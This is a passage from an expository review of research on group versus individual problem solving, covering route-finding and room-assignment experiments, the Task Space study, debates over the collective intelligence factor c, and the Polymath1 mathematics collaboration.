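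The pairs with unequal eyesight in Bahrami and colleagues' experiments suffered this kind of loss because the partners could not tell how reliable each other's confidence was. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* argues that they were not simply trying less hard, since equal and unequal pairs worked together under the same conditions throughout. Honest agents of unequal ability would have the same trouble unless they could also report how reliable they were. Copies of one model should be about equally able, so they would lose less by weighting their votes equally. They would also gain less from voting, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

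Meslec and colleagues found with the plane-crash exercise that telling a group to look for its best member is not enough. A record of who has been right before is more useful, but building one takes many questions, and a group that follows one member completely cannot do better than that member.

### Settling on one answer too soon

People working on a hard problem can look for new solutions or copy the best one they have seen. Copying helps those who are behind, but if everyone copies the same fairly good solution, nobody may find the best one. Centola's *The network science of collective intelligence* describes simulations of complex problems in which groups that shared solutions quickly tended to get stuck on fairly good ones, while groups that shared more slowly often found better ones. The simulations include no desire to conform, so communication alone can cause this loss. An early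 experiment with people gave inconsistent results, which Centola attributes partly to a design that also let players see which solutions were popular.

Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, tested whether people could get the benefits of copying without this drawback. Participants in groups of three each had 17 rounds to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. In some groups, members saw each other's routes after every round. In others they saw them only every third round, and in the rest, which were nominal groups, they never did. In a second set of trials, everyone could reload their own best earlier route with one click.

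| | Constant contact | Contact every third round | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes tried per group | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Groups that found the shortest route, with saved routes | 39.1% | 39.3% | 38.1% |

Without saved routes, groups in constant contact tried the fewest routes and were the least likely to find the shortest. Their average route was still better than that of people working apart, because members with poor routes could copy better ones. Groups in intermittent contact matched that average and found the shortest route about as often as people working apart (48.3% versus 44.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant). The experiment therefore doesn't show that contact of any kind helps a group find a better solution than its members would find separately.

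Bernstein and colleagues' experiment does offer a hint of how contact might help. In the groups with intermittent contact, even the person with the best route improved more in rounds when they could see the other two members' routes, though neither was better than their own. Their route also became more like the others' in these rounds. They were apparently taking good sections from routes that were worse overall, as solvers do when they build on each other's partial solutions.

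Letting people save their best route removed most of this benefit. People who could return to that route tried 20% to 30% fewer different routes, and the three kinds of group became almost equally likely to find the shortest one. A person can therefore settle too soon on their own earlier work, even without pressure from a group. Cooperative agents that shared a record of the best answer so far would face the same risk, unless some of them spent part of their time working without it.

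## Which tasks favour groups

How much a group loses depends partly on its task. Members rarely get in each other's way if each can work on a separate part, and they have little to argue about if anyone can check an answer. But most experiments use a single task, so when two experiments disagree, it is hard to tell whether their different tasks are the reason. Two large online experiments avoided this problem. Almaatouq and colleagues varied the difficulty of one puzzle and kept everything else the same. Hu and colleagues, whose results appeared in March 2026, compared 20 tasks under the same conditions.

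### One puzzle at five levels of difficulty

In Almaatouq and colleagues' puzzle, each dormitory room is worth a certain number of points to each student. The aim is to assign students to rooms so that the total is as high as possible and every constraint is met. An easy version has six students, four rooms and two constraints (B and E must be neighbours, and C and F can't share a room). A hard version has 18 students, eight rooms and 18 constraints. In the hard version, moving one student to a better room can break a constraint and force several others to move, so people can get stuck on a fairly good assignment that no single move improves. The researchers ranked the puzzle's five versions by how much work a standard optimisation program needed to solve them.

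The comparison used 196 groups of three and 234 people working alone, all of whom had earlier done five easier puzzles alone. Group members communicated by text chat and could move different students at the same time. Everyone had up to ten minutes per puzzle. The researchers then formed nominal groups of three from the people working alone. From each nominal group, they picked one member at random, then used the earlier puzzles to pick the member with the highest score, the one with the shortest time and the one with the highest efficiency.

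| Groups compared with | Score, all versions | Speed, hardest version | Score per minute, hardest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random member | Higher | Faster | Higher |
| Highest earlier score | Slightly lower | Faster | Higher |
| Fastest earlier | Higher | About the same | Higher |
| Most efficient earlier | Higher | About the same | Higher |

The differences in score were small. Groups scored about 0.13 standard deviations above a random member and about 0.08 below the member with the highest earlier score, and the second difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). But that member was a lenient benchmark, since these figures imply a score only about 0.2 standard deviations better than a random member's. If scores follow a bell curve, the top scorer of three on the same puzzle would be about 0.85 standard deviations above average, partly through luck, and the groups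 would have been much further behind that person.

Groups did best on efficiency, which mostly reflects speed. Scores were nearly always between 80% and 100% of the maximum, so going from the bottom to the top of that range would raise efficiency by only a quarter, while halving the time would double it. On the hardest version, groups of three took about as long as the fastest individual, so they were probably less than half as productive as that individual per minute of labour.

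### Where groups gained and lost time

The software recorded the time of every move, which allowed Almaatouq and colleagues to divide each attempt into four stages.

| Stage | Groups compared with individuals |
|---|---|
| Start to first solution | Faster on every version |
| First solution to best solution | Slower than the fastest individual on the easiest version, faster on the hardest |
| Best solution to last one tried | Slower on every version |
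| Last solution to submission | Slower on every version |

People spent most of their time on the second stage. Groups saved more time there as the puzzles got harder, while the extra time they spent on the last two stages stayed about the same. Groups were therefore slower than an average individual on simple puzzles and faster on complex ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group reaches its best solution 25% sooner than one person would, but always spends an extra 30 seconds on needless searching and agreeing to stop. If one person needs 90 seconds to find the solution, the group saves about 22 seconds but still finishes later. If one person needs five minutes, the group saves 75 seconds and finishes 45 seconds earlier.

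Almaatouq and colleagues could not establish why groups reached their best solution sooner on hard puzzles. Members may have divided the work, planned their next moves while someone else made theirs, or been more willing to settle for a good enough assignment.

The first stage may be shorter for groups because every move counts as a solution, so the stage ends when the first of three people moves a student. Groups would be faster here even if their members ignored each other. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest instead that people in groups act sooner because they feel less responsible for the outcome. Having three people to make moves could also explain why groups tried more solutions per minute than any of the individuals they were compared with.

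The groups also tried a wider range of assignments, but their best one was no better than the highest scorer's. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that the highest scorers may have understood the puzzle well enough to reject poor moves without trying them.

Groups also failed to submit their best solution about 14% of the time, compared with about 6% for the highest scorers. If everyone had submitted the best solution they found, the scores of groups and the highest scorers would not have differed statistically significantly. Almaatouq and colleagues recommend letting groups save and reload their best solution, and giving one member the power to end the task. But saving may discourage exploration, since people in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment tried fewer new routes when they could reload their best one.

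### Harder tasks don't always favour groups

Evidence from other experiments is mixed on whether groups do relatively better as tasks get harder. This matters because the problems people most want groups to solve are hard ones.

In *Better together?*, Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026) gave the room-assignment puzzle to 85 people, mostly students in the Netherlands, who worked alone or in threes over video calls. The easy version again had six students, four rooms and two constraints, and the hard one had eight students, six rooms and eight constraints. These are the average scores as a percentage of the maximum.

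| | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 94% | 94% |
| Groups of three | 100% | 90% |

The groups did significantly better on the easy version. Their lower score on the hard version narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Nederhand and colleagues present this as the opposite of the 2021 result, but they did not measure time. In the 2021 experiment, difficulty changed how groups compared on speed and efficiency, while their scores stayed above a random member's throughout. Only the groups' low score on the hard version conflicts with that experiment.

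That low score is also weak evidence. Each condition had only seven groups, and the analysis treated their 21 members as separate cases even though each group agreed on a single answer. One member shared a screen for the whole group, so the three probably couldn't move students simultaneously, as the 2021 groups could. This may have hurt their performance more on the hard puzzle, where there was more work to divide.

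Garkov, Piselli and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Problem Solving in Mixed Reality*, compared pairs with a stricter benchmark, the better result of two people working alone. Their 72 participants wore headsets that displayed a three-dimensional network, typically with about 150 points. They had to count the neighbours that two points had in common, or find the length of the shortest path between two points. Half the participants worked in pairs, and the other half worked alone and were grouped into nominal pairs for the comparison. Pairs who worked together did no better than nominal pairs, and this generally held even when a solution required more steps or the network around it was more cluttered.

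*The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020) describes an experiment in which people working alone were faster than pairs with similar training by the last third of the test. In the most complex task, identifying species, people with only general training did better with a partner trained for that task than alone or with another generalist. The partner's different knowledge made them useful, not just the difficulty of the task.

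Hu and colleagues included room assignment among their 20 tasks and again found that groups' lead over a random member grew as the task got harder. In Whac-a-Mole, a game of hitting targets as they pop up, groups instead did worse relative to both a random member and the best member as difficulty increased.

The effect of difficulty may depend on what makes a task hard. Adding students and constraints to a room-assignment puzzle makes it harder and gives a group more work to divide. A game that demands quick reactions can become harder without adding work to divide, and it may leave people less time to coordinate.

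### Twenty tasks under the same conditions

Hu and colleagues first collected 102 tasks from published experiments to choose from. They had 121 online workers rate the tasks on questions such as whether a task has an objectively correct solution and whether dividing it into parts is useful. The average ratings, plus one feature the researchers coded themselves, give each task 24 numbers between 0 and 1. Hu and colleagues call the result the Task Space because the numbers can be treated as coordinates that show how similar any two tasks are.

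They then ran 20 of the tasks at three levels of difficulty, with 193 people working alone, 134 groups of three and 106 groups of six. Each person or group did up to five tasks. The researchers compared each group with a nominal group of the same size, drawn from people who had done the same version alone. They picked the best member of each nominal group using the same scores they were comparing, so luck inflates the best member's score, more in groups of six than in groups of three.

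Groups beat a random member in 19 of the 20 tasks, but beat their best member in only five. They ranged from three times worse than their best member to 60% better, depending on the task, its difficulty and the group's size.

| Result for groups | Examples |
|---|---|
| Better than the best member | Making words from letters, recalling associations |
| Better than a random member only | Typing, room assignment |
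| Little or no advantage | Whac-a-Mole, judging moving dots |

The result for moving dots is surprising because Bahrami and colleagues' pairs beat their better member on another visual task. An experimenter who used only one of these tasks would have been wrong about the other.

Knowing a task's broad type does little to predict whether a group will beat its best member. A widely used scheme by the psychologist Joseph McGrath classes both making words and writing advertisements as tasks in which people generate ideas, yet groups beat their best member at making words but not at writing advertisements. The results varied almost as much within McGrath's types as across all the tasks.

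### Predicting the result for a new task

Hu and colleagues next tested whether their 24 features could predict group performance better than McGrath's types. They fitted a statistical model to 15 of the tasks and used it to predict the ratio of a group's score to an individual's on the other five. A ratio of 1.2 means that the group scored 20% more. These are the typical errors on the five unseen tasks (the square root of the average squared error).

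| Information used | Error, compared with best member | Error, compared with random member |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 features | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| McGrath's features only, rated from 0 to 1 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| McGrath's types | 0.37 | 0.77 |

McGrath's types were no more useful than ignoring the task and guessing the average of the first 15. Using all 24 features reduced the squared error by about 43% for both benchmarks. That reduction is probably the source of the claim in MIT Sloan's press release *How can managers best design teams and tasks?* (2026) that the task accounts for about 40% to 43% of the variance in the outcome.

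That is a real improvement, but the model's predictions are still too imprecise to settle most practical decisions. If it predicts that a group will outscore its best member by 10%, a typical error would put the true result at 18% behind or 38% ahead. Five tasks are also a small test. Hu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the individual results from those tasks, so their estimate doesn't show how much the error would change with five different tasks.

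The importance of each feature was measured by shuffling its values and seeing how much worse the model's predictions became. The most important feature was whether a task has a right answer that people can check. It accounted for about 20% of the model's error when groups were compared with their best member, and about 15% when they were compared with a random member. Groups did better when the answer was more checkable. This fits the earlier evidence on demonstrability, which found that groups do well when members can recognise a right answer.

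The amount of creative thinking a task requires came next, at just over 10% for both benchmarks, and it also favoured groups. Groups also did better on tasks with parts that people can do separately, but this accounted for only about 5% of the error in the comparison with the best member. Groups did worse when it was uncertain whether a solution would work. They did especially badly on a task that involved reasoning about a moral dilemma.

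The finding about creativity seems to conflict with the MIT Sloan release, which reports that individuals tended to outperform teams on more creative or open-ended tasks. The two examples from McGrath's scheme help explain this. Making words and writing advertisements both require creativity, but anybody can check whether a string of letters is an English word. Group members can each list as many words as possible and combine their lists. It is hard to show that one slogan will sell more than another, so the group has to debate which is better. Hu told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that bringing together different perspectives is inefficient and can lead to conflict, although people often expect it to make groups best at ambiguous problems.

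These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them directly. Hu and colleagues assigned people to tasks at random, but they did not vary one feature of a task while keeping the others fixed. Making words differs from writing advertisements in many ways besides how easy it is to check the result. With 24 features and only 15 tasks, different combinations of features could explain the results about equally well. The finding that a checkable answer matters is the most credible, because separate experiments on how groups adopt a member's answer also support it.

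### What it means to be 60% ahead

In one of the creative tasks, people thought of ways to categorise foods. Groups produced on average 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual in a nominal group, which counts as a clear success by Hu and colleagues' measure. But this doesn't mean that the groups produced more ideas than their members would have combined if they had worked separately.

Suppose that three people working apart think of 10, 9 and 8 categories. A group with a ratio of 1.6 would think of 16, which is 1.6 times as many as the best individual. The three separate lists contain 27 categories, so together they would still have more than 16 different ones unless at least 11 were duplicates. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a group's ratio would have to equal its number of members to match the total if everyone contributed as much as the best individual.

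This largely explains why groups can do well on creative tasks here but badly in brainstorming experiments, which compare a group's output with the combined output of the same number of people working alone.

The same caution applies to making words and any other task scored by counting answers. A group's higher count is no reason to have people work together if they could work apart and combine their lists afterwards.

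Neither experiment was designed to test whether groups can solve problems that none of their members could. In the 2021 experiment, more than 85% of attempts at room assignment reached at least 80% of the maximum score, so little of the puzzle was beyond individuals. Hu and colleagues compared total scores on short tasks that need little training.

The participants were also recruited online for a short session. A team that has worked together for years may know who is good at what and waste less time agreeing when to stop. It may also have specialists, whereas Hu and colleagues chose tasks that anyone could do. They expect extending the Task Space to real organisations will require new features to describe skills and long projects.

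The results also don't show how often groups beat their best member at work. The researchers collected the 102 tasks by hand from published experiments, and they chose some of the 20 deliberately. Groups beat their best member in 26% of conditions, but that figure depends on the tasks selected. A selection with more word puzzles and fewer games might have given a much higher figure. The ratings are public on a companion website from the University of Pennsylvania, so other researchers can choose tasks that differ as much as possible or concentrate on one kind.

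### Well-structured tasks

An earlier review distinguished between tasks in a similar way. According to Hu and colleagues, Graf-Drasch and three co-authors examined 21 studies in 2022 and found that groups show collective intelligence only on well-structured tasks. These tasks have answers that people can verify, or several options to choose from, and a procedure guaranteed to lead to a solution. Unscrambling words is an example, because anyone who tries enough arrangements of the letters will find the word and recognise it. Groups in the 2026 experiment had one of their largest advantages on that task.

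Many of the hardest problems meet only part of this definition. Mathematicians can check a proof, but they usually have no practical procedure that is sure to find one. If groups need such a procedure as well as a checkable answer, their success at word puzzles is weak evidence of how they would do in research.

The review also addresses a different question from the one Hu and colleagues asked, because the studies it covers use "collective intelligence" to mean that groups that do well on one task tend to do well on others. A group could consistently outperform other groups and still do worse than its best member every time.

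## The collective intelligence factor and what it measures

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman documented this in 1904, and psychologists summarise it with a single statistical factor called general intelligence, or g. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) reported in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* that groups that are good at one task also tend to be good at others. They called the equivalent factor for groups the collective intelligence factor, or c.

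### Extracting the factor

In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. Each group brainstormed, solved visual matrix puzzles, made moral judgments, planned a shopping trip and typed a difficult text under a time limit. Woolley and colleagues correlated the groups' scores on every pair of tasks. All ten correlations were positive and averaged 0.28.

The next step was factor analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the task scores that captures the most variation between groups. Tasks that correlate strongly with the others get more weight, and a group's weighted sum is its c score. The square of a task's correlation with c is the share of that task's variation that c accounts for.

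| Task | Correlation with c | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices | 0.86 | 74% |
| Typing | 0.80 | 64% |
| Shopping trip | 0.66 | 44% |
| Moral judgment | 0.42 | 18% |
| Brainstorming | 0.38 | 14% |
| Average | | 43% |

Researchers usually quote the average of 43%, which is within the 30% to 50% range typical for g. The next factor accounted for only 18% of the variance.

The figure is less impressive than it sounds. With five tasks, the first factor always accounts for at least 20% of the variation, even if the tasks have nothing in common. If every pair of k tasks has the same correlation r, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, which comes to 42% for five tasks with a correlation of 0.28. Yet at that correlation, a group's score on one task accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores on another. When Woolley and colleagues used a method that leaves out variation specific to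 each task, the first factor's share fell to 31%.

Predicting how groups do on a new task is a better test of c. At the end of the session, each group played checkers against a computer, and c correlated with the result at 0.52. With only 40 groups, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.25 to 0.72. The second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, gave similar results. The first factor accounted for 44% of the variation, and c predicted how well groups did on an architectural design task.

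### Intelligence, social sensitivity and conversation

The finding that attracted the most attention was that c seemed to depend little on the members' intelligence. Woolley and colleagues reported the following correlations with c across the two studies.

| Characteristic of the group | Correlation with c |
|---|---|
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
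| Share of women | 0.23 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Unevenness of turn-taking | −0.41 |

Social sensitivity here means a person's score on Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a test in which people choose which of four mental states a photograph of someone's eyes shows. Members of some groups wore badges that recorded who spoke, and groups in which a few people dominated the conversation had lower c scores. Women did better than men on the eyes test, which seemed to explain most of the correlation between c and the share of women in a group. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

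The correlation for social sensitivity is only slightly higher than those for intelligence, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Random assignment also made the groups fairly similar in average intelligence and social sensitivity, because the averages of random groups of three vary only about 58% as much as individual scores do. Both traits might matter more among teams that employers select differently. Nobody varied how evenly people talked, so groups might have shared the conversation more evenly because they were doing well.

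The design task provides only weak evidence that intelligence matters less in groups. Among 63 people who did the task alone, intelligence correlated with performance at 0.33. Among groups, the correlation with average intelligence was 0.18, which was not statistically significant. Even if all 152 groups did the task, a difference this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

### A strong factor doesn't require strong groups

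In the invented example below, four groups do three tasks. The number in brackets is the score each group's best member gets working alone on that task.

| Group | Puzzles | Planning | Typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 (60) | 50 (70) | 45 (65) |
| B | 45 (65) | 55 (75) | 50 (65) |
| C | 50 (60) | 60 (70) | 55 (70) |
| D | 55 (65) | 65 (75) | 60 (65) |

The groups finish in the same order on every task, five points apart, so every correlation between tasks is 1 and a single factor, c, accounts for all the variation. Yet every group does worse than its best member on every task. If better software added 25 points to each group's scores, all four groups would beat their best members on every task. The correlations and c would not change, because they depend only on how groups differ from one another.

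The correlation between c and the highest-scoring member's intelligence could be weak because groups rise above their best members or because they ignore them. Under "truth wins", a group's results on puzzles would follow those of its strongest member fairly closely, so a weak correlation could equally be a sign of process loss.

The name adds to the confusion because researchers also use "collective intelligence" to mean groups outperforming individuals. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* distinguishes the two meanings and uses the second. *Interaction among participants in a collective intelligence experiment* mixes them, introducing research on c with the assumption that groups do better than the mean of their members.

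To find out whether groups with high c beat their best members, researchers would have to compare the groups with people who did the same tasks alone. Woolley and colleagues could have done this for the design task by forming nominal groups from the 63 people who did it alone, but they reported only how those people's scores related to intelligence.

In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) gave 210 Australian students several tests, which they took both alone and in pairs. The study compared each pair with the average of its two members instead of the better one. The spread of the scores allows a rough estimate of how the better members did, assuming that partners' abilities were unrelated and that scores followed a bell curve.

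| Percentage correct | Average member | Better member (estimated) | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing products by given rules | 58 | 73 | 74 |
| Sums with a tempting wrong answer | 48 | 66 | 70 |
| Matrices | 69 | 81 | 80 |
| Australian geography | 71 | 80 | 75 |
| Diagnosis from memorised symptoms | 55 | 71 | 86 |

The pairs beat the average member on every test, but on the first three they scored roughly the same as the estimated better member. They did worse than the better member on geography, where someone who knows which state has more people usually can't prove it. They beat the better member by a wide margin only on the diagnosis test, perhaps because the partners remembered different symptoms. People took one version of that test alone and another in pairs, so practice may also have helped if the solo version came first.

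### The first replications

Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, tested whether c also appears when people can't see or hear each other. They randomly assigned 68 groups of four to work around a table or by text chat, and used a wider range of tasks, including memory and spotting patterns. The first factor accounted for 49% of the variation among face-to-face groups and 41% among online groups.

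The average score on the eyes test correlated with c at 0.53 face to face and 0.55 online. Since members of the online groups never saw each other's eyes, the test must measure something more general than reading faces. Engel and colleagues think this is the ability to work out what other people are thinking. It could also be verbal ability, because people taking the test have to choose between words for complex mental states. Blanchard and colleagues cite research suggesting that the test partly measures vocabulary. Engel and colleagues did not report the members' intelligence, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

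In 2016, Barlow and Dennis also studied groups that communicated by text, but they did not find a dominant factor. Social sensitivity was related to performance on only some tasks. They had 86 groups, according to *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Graf, Gimpel and Barlow, 2019), while Engel and colleagues had 36 online groups.

*g versus c*, a 2021 review by Rowe, Hattie and Hester, reports that the first factor explains 42% of the variation in Barlow and Dennis's data, close to the 41% in Engel and colleagues' online groups. But the results differ much more than these percentages suggest because, according to the review, Barlow and Dennis used three tasks and Engel and colleagues' analysis used eight. Even if the tasks were unrelated, the first factor would explain at least 33% of the variation with three tasks, but only 12.5% or more with eight. Assuming every pair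 of tasks is equally correlated, 42% with three tasks implies a correlation of 0.13, while 41% with eight implies 0.33.

### Is c anything more than the members' intelligence?

In one of two 2017 papers that challenged c, Credé and Howardson reanalysed six samples totalling 487 groups. They concluded that the data did not support a general factor that explains much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. In Woolley and colleagues' first study, the c factor accounts for most of the variation on matrices and typing, but for less than a fifth on moral judgment and brainstorming. Researchers could therefore look at similar results and disagree about whether c is general, depending on how much weight they give to moral judgment and brainstorming.

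Bates and Gupta ran three studies with 106 groups in Britain and India. They accepted that a common factor, c, existed but argued that it was mostly the members' own intelligence. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) quotes their finding that average individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences in group IQ. Social sensitivity, even turn-taking and the share of women had no significant relationship with c.

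A share of 80% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9, whereas Woolley and colleagues found 0.15. Part of the gap comes from the method, because Bates and Gupta's model relates intelligence to the underlying factor and so removes the measurement error in each group task. But a similar correction would raise the 0.15 only to about 0.2.

The choice of tasks might explain some of what remains, because intelligence should predict group performance best when the individual and group tests are alike. In their own experiment, Rowe, Hattie and Munro found that a group's score on matrices correlated at 0.69 with its members' average IQ, measured by a test that included matrices. However, Woolley and colleagues' first groups also did matrices, and their scores correlated with average intelligence at only 0.19, a difference nobody has fully explained.

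### The pooled analyses of 2021

Two teams pooled the available evidence in 2021 and came to different conclusions. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor, c, which predicted performance on tasks outside the test. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, and the first factor accounted for 44% of the variation on average.

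The best predictor of c was how the group collaborated, followed by the members' individual skill and then by the group's composition, which includes the share of women. In the 2010 paper, by contrast, the share of women correlated slightly more strongly with c than the members' intelligence did. The ranking may favour collaboration because researchers can observe it only while a group is working. If they observe it during the same tasks that determine c, a group having a good day will look better on both measures.

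All 22 studies came from the same research team and used its online test. Rowe, Hattie and Munro object that the analysis left out studies by other researchers, most of whom had reached different conclusions. Rowe and colleagues' 2021 review included those researchers and found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. The difference may be due to bias, or to the teams' use of different tasks, in which case c may depend on a particular set of tests.

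The review also pooled eight samples, with 857 groups, to see how well c predicted performance on a separate task. The correlation was 0.26, half of what Woolley and colleagues had found with checkers. The correlation for members' average IQ was only 0.06, but that estimate came from just five samples. Three earlier meta-analyses of IQ and group performance found an average correlation of 0.28, with a much narrower margin of error. These figures don't show that c predicts a group's future performance any better than its members' intelligence does.

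### One factor or several?

More recent studies have mostly tested whether c is a single ability. Rowe, Hattie and Munro gave 29 groups of students a set of tests and found that two factors fitted the scores better than one. One factor covered matrices, brainstorming and memory, and the other vocabulary. This resembles the distinction between reasoning and acquired knowledge in research on individuals. But with so few groups, a standard test rejected neither the one-factor nor the two-factor model at the 5% level.

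The same experiment's results are often hard to reconcile with those from 2010, though less so than they first appear. None of the three characteristics that Woolley and colleagues had emphasised was significantly related to the groups' total scores. However, the correlation for social sensitivity was 0.27, almost identical to the original 0.26, and missed significance only because the sample was small. The turn-taking result does conflict with the original, since groups with more uneven conversations did slightly better, if anything. The groups' test scores also did not predict how well they ranked equipment for surviving on the moon.

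Blanchard and colleagues found a single factor in 2025, but only after removing the geography test, which had little in common with the rest. The three remaining tests all had clear right answers. Individual intelligence correlated with the factor at 0.65, far above the 2010 figure, though both measures included matrices. Confidence and social sensitivity also helped predict the factor, but equal turn-taking did not. Two people may share a conversation more easily than five, so the turn-taking result might not hold in larger groups.

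Graf and colleagues pooled 745 groups from 13 studies in 2019, and Blanchard and colleagues credit this line of work with proposing three factors: generating ideas, resolving conflict and carrying out tasks. Woolley's own team has since moved towards a more complicated account too. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) found that the best model was hierarchical, with three factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning. It fitted especially well for established groups. The paper's numbers of studies, people and groups exactly match those of the 2021 analysis, so it appears to be a new analysis of the same data and not an independent replication.

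### What c can tell us about the best member

The most secure finding is that groups' scores on different tasks are positively correlated. Riedl and colleagues put the average correlation at 0.27, and Rowe, Hattie and Munro, who reject a single factor, found 0.26 in their own data. A group that does well on one task is therefore somewhat more likely to do well on another, whether this reflects one factor or several, and whether the cause is the members' intelligence or how they work together.

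Knowing a group's c score has modest practical value. If c correlates with performance on a new task at 0.26, the higher-scoring of two random groups will do better on that task about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a group chosen by coin toss. At the correlation of 0.52 found in the first study, it would do better about 67% of the time.

None of these studies reports how often groups beat their best members, so even a perfectly reliable c would not answer that question. Research on c could still be useful if it identified habits that reduce process loss. Equal turn-taking is a plausible candidate, because a member who never speaks can't contribute a fact or correct a mistake. But when one member is much more able than the others, equal turns could give that person too little time. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning some groups to take equal turns and comparing every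 group's score with what its best member scored alone.

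## Polymath1 and the record of the projects that followed

In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether "massively collaborative mathematics" was possible, meaning whether a large group could solve a research problem by discussing it in public. Most mathematicians work alone or with one or two others. The physicist Michael Nielsen quotes the post at length in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*

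Gowers was asking about problems that do not split naturally into many separate tasks, unlike the search for large primes, which can be shared among thousands of computers. He saw two possible advantages of a large group for such problems. It is more likely to include somebody who has the lucky idea, as in the arithmetic of "truth wins". Its members also know more between them. If one person proposes a lemma (a minor result on the way to a proof), somebody else may already know that it is false, which the first person might take weeks to discover alone.

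### A theorem about noughts and crosses

If the rows and columns of a noughts-and-crosses board are numbered from 1 to 3, each square has two coordinates. In a combinatorial line, one or more coordinates go from 1 to 3 together and any others stay fixed. The combinatorial lines are the three rows, the three columns and the diagonal through (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3). The other diagonal doesn't count, because one coordinate rises while the other falls.

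A player can fill six squares without completing a combinatorial line:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | ✗ | ✗ |
| Row 2 | ✗ | ✗ | |
| Row 3 | ✗ | | ✗ |

A player cannot fill seven cells without completing a line, because every row needs a gap. The maximum is 18 of the 27 cells on a three-dimensional board and 450 of 729 in six dimensions, so the share falls from 67% to 62%. In 1991 Furstenberg and Katznelson proved the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which implies that this share approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows, whatever the width of the board. More exactly, for every width k and every positive share δ, once the board has enough dimensions, any set with at least a share δ of the cells contains a combinatorial line.

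Their proof used ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run, and could not show how many dimensions are enough. Gowers proposed looking for an elementary proof based on combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. The group's paper, Polymath (2009), *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem*, describes such a proof as a key goal in the field. An elementary proof would also give a new proof of Szemerédi's theorem, a famous result about evenly spaced numbers.

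Mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true. *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* (Rehmeyer, 2010) reports that Gowers was fairly sure an elementary proof existed, because closely related theorems had one. At first he wanted to know only whether a particular approach, which he had not managed to make work alone, could prove the theorem for boards of width three. *The Polymath project* (Nielsen, 2009) reports that he put the chances of success at "substantially less than 100%".

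### How the collaboration worked

Gowers set out twelve rules. Comments should be short and easy to understand, and half-formed ideas were welcome. Anyone who thought they could answer a question by going away to work on it for two weeks should instead explain why they thought so, and see whether the group could answer it sooner. Gowers hoped nobody would have to think very hard, because a big idea would emerge from many small ones. The group would publish any result under a collective pseudonym, with a link to the whole discussion.

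These rules addressed some of the losses that psychologists had found in laboratory groups. People could write at any time, whereas members of brainstorming groups have to wait their turn to speak. The dated public record showed who had contributed what, which made it harder to leave the work to others. It also gave people a reason to share ideas quickly, because somebody else might post them first.

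The discussion opened on 1 February 2009 with 38 observations by Gowers. According to Nielsen's *Introduction to the Polymath Project and “Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers”*, six people posted 24 comments in the first 24 hours. They were four professors, a graduate student and a high-school teacher. Terence Tao, like Gowers, had won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Four days after the discussion opened, he started a second one on his own blog, asking how many cells a player could fill on boards with only a few dimensions.

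Jason Dyer, a mathematics teacher in Arizona, worked on a puzzle that seemed relevant to this question. Fujimura's problem starts with coins in a triangular grid and asks how many someone can remove before the triangles are gone. To see the connection, we can sort the nine squares of the ordinary board by how many 1s, 2s and 3s their coordinates contain, and arrange the six types in a triangle:

| | | 11 | | |
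|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| | 12, 21 | | 13, 31 | |
| 22 | | 23, 32 | | 33 |

In this picture, the three squares of any combinatorial line lie at the corners of an upright triangle. Row 2, for example, consists of 21, 22 and 23. Removing the types at the top (11) and in the middle of the bottom row (23 and 32) breaks every upright triangle, so it also breaks every line. The squares that remain are the six crosses on the board above.

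Dyer could not follow all the advanced arguments, and he described Fujimura's problem as easy but unexplored. The puzzle did not relate to the main problem as he and others had expected, but his work on it still contributed significantly to the final proof, according to Aron (2011), in *How to build the global mathematics brain*. Tao's question grew into a separate subproject with its own paper, which gives the exact numbers for boards of up to six dimensions.

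The main proof used a density increment, a technique Klaus Roth had introduced in the 1950s, rather than the approach Gowers had suggested. Suppose a set fills 30% of a very large board without containing a line. The proof shows the board must contain a smaller board on which the set fills a larger share, say 31%. The same argument applies to the smaller board, and so on. If the share rises by at least one percentage point each time, it passes 100% within 71 steps. That is impossible, so the set must contain a line.

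Methods from ergodic theory, the older approach, partly inspired one step of the elementary proof. Tim Austin then wrote a new ergodic proof inspired by some of the blog comments.

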